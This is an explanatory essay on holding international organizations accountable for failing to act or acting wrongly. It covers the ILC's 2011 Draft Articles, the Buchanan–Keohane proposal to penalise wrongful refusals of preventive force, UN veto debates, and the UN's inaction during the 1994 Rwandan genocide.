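# Accountability of International Bodies for Failing to Act and for Acting Wrongly

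## Accountability after the fact and what counts as wrongful inaction

An international organization is a body that states set up under international law, with a legal personality separate from theirs. The United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization are examples. States give these bodies work that governments struggle to do alone, such as peacekeeping, development lending and watching for epidemics. The accountability of these organizations concerns who can make them answer when that work goes badly, by what standard, and with what result.

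For more than a century, the accountability of international organizations did not exist as a legal subject, according to *The (Possible) Responsibility of IOM under International Law*, a study of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) by the international lawyer Jan Klabbers. Organizations dealt with their member states, and the law made no provision for anyone else they might harm. Then in the mid-1980s the International Tin Council, a London-based organization, became insolvent. Its creditors sued the member states in the British courts and lost, and lawyers began to notice that an organization could itself do wrong. Klabbers suspects it is no accident that large sums of money drew their attention, rather than the suffering of ordinary people.

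An organization can do wrong by intervening when it should not have, or by failing to act when it should have. A complaint about an intervention starts with an event that investigators can examine, including a dated order, the unit that carried it out, and the damage it caused. When an organization fails to act, the harm usually has another direct cause, such as a militia, a virus or a borrowing government. The organization's share of the harm is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had acted. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, so a complaint about inaction starts with a hypothesis. But refusals sometimes leave evidence, such as an unanswered cable or a recorded vote, and a fair judgment of an intervention also depends on what would have happened without it.

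"Accountability" often means little more than blame. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it more strictly, as a party's right to hold a body to a standard, to judge whether the body met it, and to impose a consequence if it did not. Both sides must also broadly accept that the standard is legitimate and that the judge is entitled to judge, so one state bombing another to "hold it accountable" does not qualify. This definition covers inaction as well as action, and the paper quotes an older formula from the political scientist Ronald Oakerson, on which to be accountable is to answer for one's "action or inaction". If refusals to act escape scrutiny, it is because of the available procedures rather than the concept of accountability.

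The definition leaves open who should judge. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which a body answers to those who gave it power, from a participation model, in which it answers to those its decisions affect. World Bank officials who say they answer to their superiors, and ultimately to states, are using the delegation model. Campaigners who call the Bank unaccountable are thinking of the people its projects affect. Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organizations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. That may well be true on the delegation model, but it helps little when a body fails to act, because the states entitled to complain may be the ones that wanted nothing done.

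Accountability also comes in legal, political and administrative forms. Legal accountability, as Klabbers loosely defines it, means using a more or less legal mechanism to test an organization's acts against more or less legal standards. Political accountability comes mainly from the member states, which can withhold money, threaten to leave or remove the head of the organization, as they did with José Bustani at the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Money can give a member considerable influence. In 2019 the United States gave the IOM almost $600 million in voluntary contributions, while the next largest donor gave under $100 million. But collective control works only if the members agree that something went wrong, and it does little for outsiders. Administrative accountability operates inside the organization, through superiors, inspectors and internal inquiries. These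 forms overlap, since an internal panel that applies written rules is much like a court.

Ex post accountability applies after a decision, once its results are known. Ex ante accountability applies before it, for example through a duty to consult or to publish an assessment. Grant and Keohane reserve the term "accountability" for mechanisms that operate after the fact, so they count impeachment as accountability but treat a presidential veto as a check. They add that the prospect of a sanction can deter officials beforehand. It can deter inaction only if officials expect someone to examine their refusals to act.

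### Five questions

Wrongful inaction, then, means not acting despite a duty to act, knowledge of the danger and the capacity to do something about it. To test a real case one needs to ask about the likely effect of acting and about the available judge too, which makes five questions:

1. Was there a duty to act?
2. Did the body know of the danger?
3. Could it have acted?
4. Would acting have helped?
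5. Who can judge the failure and impose a remedy?

A body's capacity to act is easily confused with the effect its action would have had. A peacekeeping force may have had the soldiers and vehicles to evacuate a town, even if the residents would have died on the road. Whether the force was at fault is then a separate question from what it owes the families. Even when a body had the duty, the knowledge and the means to act, there may be nobody with the authority to find against it.

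The same questions apply to wrongful intervention, with some changes. They become whether the body exceeded its powers or acted on insufficient grounds, what it knew at the time, whether it had a less harmful option, and whether holding back would have turned out better. The question of who can judge does not change.

### The 2011 Articles

The nearest thing to a general law on the matter is the *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, modelled them closely on the articles it completed for states in 2001. In international law, responsibility means the legal consequence of breaching an international obligation. The draft articles define a wrongful act as "an action or omission" that is attributable to the organization and breaches one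 of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to an organization if the law treats it as the organization's own. This covers the conduct of its organs and agents when they perform their functions, even if they exceed their authority. It also covers the conduct of troops or officials lent by a state, if the organization has "effective control" over that conduct.

The Articles thus treat omissions and actions equally. According to the commentary, however, an omission is a breach only when the organization had an international obligation "to take some positive action" and did not take it. The Articles do not supply that obligation. Primary rules set out what an organization must do, and secondary rules determine what follows when it fails to do it. The Commission wrote only secondary rules. Anyone who wants to use the Articles against a passive organization has to find the duty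 in a treaty, the organization's own constitution, or general international law.

Under Article 12(3), the breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues. Suppose an organization has a duty to prevent a massacre and does nothing for three months. It breaches that duty only when the killing begins. If no killing happens, it has not breached the duty, however negligent it was. An organization can therefore be held accountable for failing to prevent an event only once the event has begun. A duty to inspect or to report would work differently, because neglecting it can be a breach without any disaster. The commentary confirms that damage is not a general requirement and that whether it is required depends on the particular obligation.

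Harm alone does not prove a breach. An organization may owe a particular result, or it may owe only due diligence, meaning the measures reasonably available to it. If it owes only due diligence and takes those measures, it has not breached its obligation even if the harm still occurs. The International Law Commission also considers an organization that is obliged to stop its member states from doing something. If a member does it anyway, the organization's breach is its own failure to prevent the conduct, not the conduct itself. This distinction is useful because the direct wrongdoer in a case of inaction is often someone other than the organization.

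Part Three of the text, also available as the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), sets out the consequences of a breach. A responsible organization must stop a continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury it caused, by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", which can be an acknowledgement or a formal apology. A claimant can establish many breaches without showing that action would have helped, but that question matters for reparation, which covers only injury that the breach caused. Part Three describes duties owed to states, other organizations or the international community as a whole, and leaves open whether individuals have rights of their own.

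The Articles have limited authority because they are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them in December 2011, which neither adopted nor rejected them. The International Law Commission's guide *Responsibility of international organizations* lists resolutions in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023 that took note of them again. The 2023 resolution postponed the question of a convention to the 2026 session. *Responsibility of international organizations*, from the Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee), summarizes the 2023 debate. Some delegations thought that the Articles reflected existing customary law, while others saw many of them as proposals for new law. Several opposed a convention, partly because there was so little practice to base it on. Some complained of a "cycle of inaction" in how the committee handles the Commission's work.

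The Commission acknowledged from the start that practice was scarce. It wrote that its provisions "do not necessarily yet have the same authority" as those on states, and that organizations and governments are often unwilling to disclose the relevant correspondence. Courts do use the Articles, though. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights quoted the Commission's draft rule on effective control when it decided that British forces' detention of a man in Basrah was attributable to the United Kingdom and not to the UN. The Articles are probably best described as an influential restatement, firmer on attribution, where judges have had some material to work with, than on breach by omission.

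### Klabbers's objection

Klabbers (2022) argues in *Responsibility as Opportunism* that the problem is more fundamental than a lack of practice, because the Commission borrowed a design that suits states, and obligation, attribution and causation all fit organizations badly.

Organizations sign few treaties, and most of those concern their headquarters, legal status or own operations. Klabbers writes that no organization except the European Union is a party to any human rights, humanitarian law or environmental convention. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1980 that "general rules of international law" also bind organizations, but lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers all of customary law. The lack of clear obligations is the most damaging part of the critique for complaints of inaction, because an omission breaks no law unless there was a duty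 to act. Klabbers himself has proposed a partial remedy called role responsibility, the idea that an organization's mandate can create such a duty.

He illustrates attribution with a case in which NATO authorizes the use of force and Belgian troops then kill someone. The killing would not have happened without both NATO's authorization and Belgium's acceptance of NATO's authority. Saying that NATO effectively controlled the Belgians ignores that Belgium is a sovereign state that agreed to take part, while treating NATO as Belgium's instrument denies that NATO has any will of its own. Within a state, a hierarchy settles such questions, but there is often no hierarchy between an organization and its members.

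The Articles offer some help here. Under Article 17, an organization is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by authorizing members to do what it may not do itself, and they do it "because of that authorization". But this requires an obligation of NATO's own, and the word "because" introduces causation, which the law of responsibility otherwise leaves mostly to the stage of reparation. The provision still helps Klabbers's case more than it hurts it. His example is harder in reverse. If NATO refuses to authorize force and civilians die, NATO, Belgium and every other member have all failed to act, whereas a wrongful killing can at least be traced to a soldier.

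Klabbers argues that when many actors are involved, blame goes wherever a rule or procedure happens to be available. One of his cases is the Lesotho Highlands Water Project, a dam scheme to which the World Bank contributed perhaps three per cent of the money. Complaints went to the Bank because it had a complaints body and most of the other funders did not. This does not show that the complaints were misdirected. Klabbers cites a World Bank report that says the Bank's money went to key components and its supervision reassured the other lenders, so the Bank may have had a large share of the influence despite its small share of the funding. He accepts that plain wrongdoing, such as a UN refugee official punishing people in a camp, does not raise this problem, but he thinks such cases are rare and cases like the dam are fairly typical.

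His distinction between moral failure and breach of a legal obligation is harder to avoid. The Articles cover only legal breaches. Member states and internal inquiries can apply other standards, such as the organization's own promises, and these may be the only standards available for judging inaction.

### Immunity

A complainant with a clear breach would usually turn to a national court, but most of these courts cannot hear the claim because international organizations have immunity, a legal protection from being sued there. States grant immunity by treaty and statute so that no single government can steer or harass a shared organization through its own judges. It typically covers official acts, which make up most of what an organization does or neglects to do. In Namibia, Klabbers reports, people caught up in a dispute over moving a refugee camp considered suing the UN refugee agency and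 found that it was immune. However, the International Court of Justice said in 1999, in a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, that immunity is "distinct from the issue of compensation" and that the UN may have to bear responsibility for damage. An organization can therefore owe reparation that no national court will order, a position that the Srebrenica litigation tested.

International courts rarely fill the gap, since the International Court of Justice hears contentious cases only between states. The Commission has recently taken up this problem. According to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026), it adopted on first reading, on 29 May 2026, draft guidelines on settling organizations' disputes, so governments and organizations can still comment. A month earlier, Oyarzabal (2026), speaking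 as a member of the Commission, described the central tension in that work as one between organizations' immunities and "access to justice for private parties".

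## The Buchanan and Keohane proposal to penalise both wrong interventions and wrong refusals

Courts rarely examine a refusal to act, and few people have tried to design a procedure that would. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, co-author of the definition of accountability given earlier, designed one for a very hard case. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane 2004) asks when states may start a war to head off a danger that is neither present nor imminent. Their answer included penalties for states that wrongly said no to such a war.

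Preventive force, unlike pre-emption, is used before an attack is imminent. The United States made preventive war its policy in 2002, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without authorization from the UN Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. Buchanan and Keohane, like most authorities, read the law as prohibiting preventive force unless the Council authorizes it. In *Grasping neither war nor peace*, a critical study of such schemes, Banta (2018) summarizes their complaint that this rule is too strict, because one permanent member can block a justified action for reasons unrelated to its merits, and also too lax, because members who propose or approve an unjustified action are accountable to nobody.

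### How the scheme works

Under the proposal, a state that wants to use preventive force must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states to get authorization. It then presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards. The threat must be grave. In Banta's account, someone must be planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. The impartial body evaluates whether what supporters and opponents told the Council was accurate and whether their actions were proportionate.

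If the reviewers find against them, interveners pay compensation, and those occupying territory also lose much of their power to make decisions there. Occupiers keep their duties under the Fourth Geneva Convention to maintain order and provide food and medical care. A strong state might promise compensation and then not pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put assets in escrow beforehand. The agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran in 1981 also used escrow.

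Banta reports that if the reviewers vindicate the interveners, the interveners would count as having done a "public service for the world", and states that had not shared the burden might have to pay for reconstruction or take on peace enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane compare such states to conscientious objectors, who may avoid military service but are expected to accept equivalent burdens and risks, for example as medics. The comparison makes the penalty for refusal look rather mild, since an objector who serves as a medic is sharing a burden without having been found guilty of anything.

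If the Council blocks the action, Buchanan and Keohane would let the state take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own procedures for accountability before and after any action.

The reviewers would ask whether a claim was reasonable as well as whether it was true. Nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane suggested that the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that there was good reason to believe so. Showing either would presumably have helped its case. An opponent of an intervention who made an honest mistake on good evidence should be able to offer the same excuse.

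The scheme penalises refusals without assuming any duty to act. Buchanan and Keohane admit that their moral argument seems to make prevention obligatory, but they leave the obligation out to keep the proposal feasible. A state that votes no is instead accountable for what it told the Council and for its share of the costs. This avoids the need to establish a duty to act, which makes it so hard to assign responsibility for omissions under the 2011 Articles. The approach is clever, but a government can get around it by voting no and saying only that it is unconvinced, which leaves a reviewer almost nothing to prove false later.

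### What a second penalty changes

The numerical example below illustrates the effect of penalising refusals. It does not appear in Buchanan and Keohane's paper.

Let p be the chance that the threat is real, A the penalty for wrongful action and R the penalty for wrongful refusal. Suppose that a state cares only about penalties. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is (1 − p)A. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected penalty is pR. It does better by acting when pR is greater than (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p is greater than A/(A + R).

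| Penalty for wrongful refusal | Share of wrongful refusals that reviewers establish | The state acts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | – | 1 (so it never acts) |
| R = A | all | 0.50 |
| R = 9A | all | 0.10 |
| R = 9A | half | 0.18 |
| R = 9A | one in ten | 0.53 |

With no penalty for wrong refusal, the state never acts, however strong the evidence. With equal penalties, it acts when the threat is more likely than not to be real. If the penalty for wrong refusal (R) is nine times the penalty for wrong intervention (A), it acts whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds one in ten. Acting on such a small chance is sensible if an unprevented attack would do nine times as much harm as a needless war, but reckless if the two would do equal harm. Ideally, the ratio of the penalties would match the ratio of the harms.

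The last two rows assume that reviewers catch every wrongful intervention but miss some wrongful refusals. If they establish only half of the refusals, a penalty of 9A deters no more than a certain penalty of 4.5A, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Restoring it would require a penalty of 18A. If they establish only one refusal in ten, a state facing a penalty of 9A still waits until the threat is more likely than not. Real governments also care about casualties, allies and elections, so the figures do not predict how any of them would behave. They do show that the penalty's effect depends heavily on whether anyone can prove a wrongful refusal. The same calculation applies to any body that can wrongly act or wrongly fail to act, including a future AI regulator.

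### Proving a wrongful refusal and collecting the penalty

In the steps that Buchanan and Keohane list, the evaluation comes after the preventive action has occurred. Opponents are therefore most exposed to a penalty when the action goes ahead despite their opposition. For example, the Council might refuse to authorise an intervention that the coalition of democracies then approves, and investigators might find the weapons after troops go in. If the opponents prevail and nobody acts, nothing in those steps triggers a review. This is a serious gap, because the refusals that escape review are the ones that prevented action.

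One could add a review of refusals, but the reviewers would have to work out what force would have achieved. If the feared attack comes, the threat was evidently real, but the reviewers still have to decide whether an intervention would have stopped it without doing unacceptable harm. If no attack comes, the government in question may have been harmless, deterred, or just slow, and it has no reason to let inspectors in to find out which.

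Buchanan and Keohane give an example of the trade-off between acting early and being sure. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 the threat was harder to avert. A commission reviewing a 1936 refusal to act could hardly have faulted it in 1937, but could easily have done so in 1945, perhaps unfairly, because it would have drawn on what people had learned since the decision.

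A commission could more easily judge whether a refusal was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, since it could seldom show that the rejected war would have gone well. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whose similar proposal Banta also examines, would weigh the expected harm, its likelihood, the usual criteria for a just war and the legal record of both sides, and let strength on one count make up for weakness on another. A commission could apply a similar test to the Council's debates. With access to a government's intelligence files, it could also discover if that government had denied a danger its own analysts had reported.

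A permanent member of the Security Council could block a penalty by vetoing a finding against itself. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt a suggestion by the international lawyer Thomas Franck. Under the UN Charter, procedural decisions need nine votes and no member can veto them, so the Council could decide in advance to treat votes on the commission's membership, its report and any penalties as procedural. The permanent members would presumably have to let that decision through, knowing that they might later be penalised themselves.

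Escrow is similarly one-sided. The Council's approval is worth a lot of money to an intervener. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not approved. A state seeking approval might well agree to make a deposit in return for support, but a state that only wants to oppose an intervention has no reason to do so because it needs nothing from the Council.

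According to Banta, Buchanan later argued that such states would still take part because they want to restrain powerful ones. That is plausible for small countries but much less so for permanent members, which can already restrain others with a veto. Some critics Banta surveys think only something close to a world sovereign could make the arrangement binding.

Penalties for refusal might also push states into wars. The philosopher David Luban warns that a general rule permitting preventive war would allow too many such wars. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, a review of Buchanan's collected essays, adds that states contemplating such a war have incentives to get the answer wrong and to withhold some of what they know. Lister doubts that including more governments in the discussion would solve this. He also points out that if states with recent records of serious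 human rights violations were excluded, as Buchanan suggests, nearly every state likely to use the scheme would be ineligible, including the United States.

Vetoes should arguably be easy to cast. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist I. L. Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it disables the Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A heavy penalty on vetoes would weaken that protection.

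Buchanan replies, in Banta's summary, that such critics assume today's incentives will persist in a system designed to change them. Banta calls the result a stalemate, since nobody can observe institutions that do not exist. Rash intervention seems the lesser danger, though, because it would require a large R (the penalty for a wrong refusal) that reviewers could both establish and collect, and R is the penalty they would find hardest to impose. If the scheme reliably punished mistaken wars but rarely punished mistaken refusals, states would probably become more cautious than they are now.

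### Lee on liability and Banta on the aftermath

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee objected that no procedure can solve the problem with preventive war. He argued that its defenders must show how a state can be morally liable to attack for aggression that others only expect from it, and that Buchanan and Keohane had failed to do so.

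Lee (2007), in *Preventive Intervention*, developed the argument by analogy with criminal law. A court can convict someone of conspiracy or attempt before the intended crime has happened, but only if that person has taken a step toward committing it. Someone who merely intends a crime can still change his mind. Likewise, a state may strike at an opponent that has begun an attack, but an opponent that has not begun one has done nothing to forfeit its rights, and neither have the soldiers who would be targeted. UN approval does not obviously help, since a law that authorizes preventive detention does not make it right to detain a person who has taken no harmful step.

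In *Justifying Preventive Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2005) replied to Lee and stood by their claim that preventive force could be justified if states decided on it through an appropriate process. In a passage that Banta quotes, they argued that such a process helps keep a war proportionate despite "the considerable risks that toppling a regime might engender", which is a point about consequences more than liability.

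Buchanan's later work goes further. If a state may strike first against an imminent attack, he sees no obvious reason why it may never strike against one expected later, provided that the target is wrongfully imposing a dire risk on others. The target is then liable for the risk it imposes now, whatever it does in future. This considerably narrows the disagreement, because a government building a weapon for a planned massacre has arguably taken the kind of step that Lee requires. The argument does less to justify the deaths that a strike would cause. Buchanan argues that many of the soldiers are legitimate targets, especially if the attacker first gives them a chance to surrender, but Lister was not fully persuaded and was "much more taken aback" by how little care Buchanan gave to civilian casualties.

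Lee's argument about liability is limited, since he treats humanitarian intervention as morally different because its purpose is to protect people from their own government's abuses, not to prevent an attack on the intervener. A scheme that penalised refusals only when mass killing was already under way would largely avoid his objection.

Lee's argument about consequences is harder to avoid. He calls the proposal imaginative and grants that approval and review could prevent some of the harm that unilateral wars do. But he thinks this depends on how far states already respect international authority. If they respect it little, they will treat an authorized preventive war as a precedent for unauthorized wars of their own, and in 2007 he judged that respect fairly low. Lee adds in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11* that rules on force often succeed by drawing a bright line, such as "no first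 use", whereas a rule with procedural exceptions depends on judgments that are controversial and prone to bias.

Banta is more concerned with what happens after the fighting. He imagines a 2003 Iraq War that met the scheme's conditions, with strong evidence of weapons and terrorist links, little suspicion of American motives, and a prior American commitment to accept the findings of an impartial review. The invasion would have gone much as it did, and Banta assumes the reviewers would have approved it, but he argues that the occupation would probably still have failed.

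Research on nation-building suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or more than 500,000 troops for Iraq's 25 million people. The United States never had 200,000 there. Announcing half a million in advance would have looked like a plan of conquest, but a smaller force could not stop the looting after the state collapsed. The scheme would not have prevented the decision to disband the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. Banta cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them attributable to the aftermath.

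This is a single counterfactual about a badly run occupation, and a limited strike on a weapons site would not raise the same difficulty. But it does show that a commission's verdict could depend on when it reports. On Banta's assumptions, a commission that reported soon after the invasion would have cleared the interveners and perhaps billed France, which had vehemently opposed the war. One that reported four years later might have concluded that France was right about the war even though it was wrong about the weapons.

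### The 2011 revision

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane were writing about humanitarian emergencies and threatened democracies, and they now argued that the Security Council's main fault was its failure to act. They wrote that none of its interventions had led to large-scale human rights abuses, whereas its inaction during the Rwandan genocide had contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Buchanan and Keohane still regarded the Council as legitimate. In their view it does more good than the world could expect without it, and studies of peacekeeping find positive effects overall. They denied only that its legitimacy is exclusive. Exclusive legitimacy would mean that nobody else may act in its field without its permission. The Council has repeatedly failed to authorize justified interventions, and it is unlikely to improve because it has no systematic procedures for accountability and its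 permanent members will not give up the veto. They argued that if an institution keeps failing at one of its main tasks and obstructs others who might perform it, others may try to build something better, so long as the attempt has a reasonable chance of success and an acceptably low risk of harm.

That last condition led them to turn against part of their own 2004 scheme. They now doubted the value of a coalition of democracies, which Russia and China would see as hostile and which could damage cooperation on trade and climate. They preferred what they called a precommitment regime, in which a democratic government would sign a contract in advance allowing chosen states to intervene on its territory if, for example, a military coup overthrew it. The Security Council could cancel the contract by nine votes, with no veto. Deadlock in the Council usually blocks intervention, but here it would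 leave the contract in force.

Under the later review, however, an independent body would examine what the intervention had achieved, whether the case for it had been credible, and whether the interveners had behaved as they said they would. It would not examine the states that had blocked action in the Council. Buchanan and Keohane observed that permanent members have little incentive to use the veto responsibly and seldom suffer for using it badly, but they no longer proposed a penalty, so R in the illustration returns to zero. A guarantor state that failed to act would risk only its reputation. The 2011 design is probably more realistic, but it provides a way to act despite wrongful refusals without punishing the states that make them.

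### What the UN does about a veto

UN members have also mostly worked around refusals. In 1950 the Council could back South Korea against the North only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet representative returned and began to use the veto, the United States and others turned to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution allows the Assembly to make non-binding recommendations to states when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from carrying out its responsibility for peace.

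The legal scholar Michaela Hailbronner calls this reasoning an argument from failure, in which one institution claims a power because the institution that normally holds it has failed to use it. According to her *Arguments from Failure in International Law* (2025), the Assembly has used the power sparingly. It has relied on the resolution to recommend military action only in Korea, though Hailbronner thinks the resolution was also legally important for the peacekeeping force the Assembly created during the 1956 Suez crisis. More recently, calls on Russia to end its aggression against Ukraine have cited it. The Council loses some authority when the Assembly steps in, but the member that cast the veto loses nothing else.

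Hailbronner also explains why the Council's inaction is hard to call a breach of law. Under the Charter, the Council "may" take measures, which leaves it wide discretion. The Charter also expressly provides for the veto, so using it is not in itself an abuse. Some interventions would do more harm than good. Lawyers also disagree about who decides that the Council has failed, and whether doing too little counts as a failure to act.

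She suggests some ways to tell a failure from a mere disagreement. The Council might itself refer the matter to the Assembly, in a procedural vote that no member can veto. A single veto against an otherwise united Council is a stronger sign of failure than a real division, and a large majority in the Assembly is also a sign. These signs are more practical than Buchanan and Keohane's review, because a body can check them without deciding how a hypothetical war would have ended. But they measure agreement, and a large majority can be wrong.

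Hailbronner thinks such arguments work only between institutions that share a legal framework and are expected to cooperate, like the organs of the UN. She rejects them when states use them to justify intervening in other states without UN approval, because the risk of abuse by the powerful is too high. She would presumably also reject them for the coalition of democracies in the 2004 scheme.

Since 2022 every veto has had an automatic, though smaller, consequence. The General Assembly's president must convene a formal meeting within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already dealing with the situation in an emergency special session. Arrocha Olabuenaga records in *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262* that the Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote on 26 April 2022 and held the first debate under it on 8 June, after a veto by China and Russia. According to Security Council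 Report's *In Hindsight* (2026), no UN body had previously acted to modify the use of the veto.

By the time the Assembly reviewed the rule in 2025, 17 vetoes had triggered 17 meetings, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*. At least three more debates followed in 2026, bringing the total to at least 20. A table kept by United Nations University lists one on 16 April, after China and Russia vetoed a draft on the Middle East. On 1 October the Assembly discussed the same two countries' veto of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia's veto of 30 October, on Western Sahara, led to the third. There have been somewhat more vetoes than debates since 2022 because some vetoes went to emergency sessions instead.

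There is little sign that the debates deter vetoes. The research organization Security Council Report (2026) counted seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and four vetoes in 2025. In March 2025 the Assembly's president said that vetoes had kept rising since 2022 and asked members how to make the debates more binding, according to Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025). These figures are not conclusive, because vetoes tend to follow wars and nobody can count the vetoes that governments decided not to cast.

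The rule's supporters mostly make a more modest claim. Italy told the Assembly in 2024 that an automatic meeting increases transparency and accountability, according to the United Nations' record of the debate. UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024) reports that the United States praised the rule in similar terms that year. In 2025, the United States cast two vetoes over the war in Gaza.

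The debates meet only part of Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability. They provide a public explanation, but no agreed standard, no finding and no penalty beyond embarrassment. They also take place within days of the veto, usually before anyone can know how much harm the refusal has done.

In the Western Sahara case, for example, a Russian veto ended a UN mission that had lasted 35 years. Three days earlier, a Russian envoy had defended the veto as a safeguard that the UN's founders built in to prevent new global threats, the legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026). Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, argues from earlier precedents that the General Assembly has three ways to respond. Writing on an advocacy site, Observer (2026) described speakers in the Assembly's debate as divided over Morocco's autonomy plan, self-determination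 and the loss of the mission, in *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso*. The North Africa Post's *UN General Assembly Debate on Russian Veto Draws Broad Backing* (2026) reported wide support for Morocco's plan. On 11 November, after a second day of speeches, the Assembly adjourned with speakers still waiting and no date for hearing them.

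## The United Nations in Rwanda and the duty that comes with a mandate

The UN failed to act in Rwanda without anyone casting a veto. On 21 April 1994, two weeks into a genocide that killed about 800,000 people, the Security Council voted unanimously to withdraw most of its peacekeepers. In December 1999 the UN published an independent inquiry into its actions during the genocide. The report draws on internal UN cables, so it shows unusually clearly what the organization knew while it was failing to act. Klabbers used the case to develop his idea of role responsibility.

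### What the UN knew and decided

In August 1993 the Rwandan government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania that called for a neutral international force. Brigadier-General Roméo Dallaire of Canada led a UN team to Rwanda that month and estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, doubted that the Security Council would approve that many and asked for 2,548. Its doubts were probably justified, since the United States had suggested a symbolic force of 100 and France thought 1,000 would be enough. In October the Council created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), which Dallaire commanded, but dropped a proposal that the mission help recover illegal weapons.

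The planners apparently had not seen a UN human rights report from the same August. In it, Waly Bacre Ndiaye found that attackers were targeting Tutsi solely for their ethnicity, and discussed whether this might be genocide. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered his troop estimate if he had known of the report.

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia. The man said the militia had trained 1,700 men and spread them around Kigali, the capital. He said he had been ordered to register all the city's Tutsi, and he suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He claimed his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. He offered to reveal a cache of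 at least 135 weapons. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he warned that the offer could be a trap.

Headquarters replied in the name of Kofi Annan, then head of peacekeeping, in a cable signed by his deputy, Iqbal Riza. It forbade the raid as beyond UNAMIR's mandate and wrote that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. It told Dallaire and the mission's political head, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana instead and give him 48 hours to report what he had done about it. The two men did so and also briefed the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. The president never reported back, and the head of his party reportedly ordered the militia's weapons to be distributed faster. Nobody told the Security Council about Dallaire's cable. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General, said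 he saw it only later. In February the mission asked again for permission to go after arms caches, and headquarters again refused.

On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane. By the next day soldiers and militia were killing Tutsi and moderate politicians, and soldiers had murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, as the militia had planned, and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. Nigeria proposed strengthening UNAMIR. The United States at first wanted a complete withdrawal, while Britain and Russia preferred to leave a token presence, the option the Council eventually chose. On 29 April, when the estimated death toll was 200,000, Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider. It authorized a larger force on 17 May, but member states sent hardly any troops.

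| Date | Size of the force |
|---|---|
| August 1993 | 4,500 (Dallaire's estimate of what he needed) |
| September 1993 | 2,548 (the Secretary-General's recommendation) |
| 21 April 1994 | about 270 (the Council's reduced force) |
| 17 May 1994 | 5,500 (the Council's new authorization) |
| 25 July 1994 | 550 (troops actually available) |

By late July the RPF had won the war, and its victory had ended the genocide.

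### The 1999 inquiry

Annan was Secretary-General by March 1999, when he commissioned the inquiry with the Council's approval, in effect ordering an investigation of himself. He promised the investigators unrestricted access to UN records, and they got it, according to the United Nations' *Kofi Annan Emphasizes Commitment to Enabling UN Never Again to Fail* (1999). Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, led the team, which also included Han Sung-Joo, a former South Korean foreign minister, and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian general.

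The inquiry team interviewed more than 100 people but did not see national governments' papers. Carlsson explained in the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999) that the team also could not interview Madeleine Albright, who represented the United States at the UN in 1994. The evidence is therefore much better on the Secretariat than on the governments that controlled the votes and the troops.

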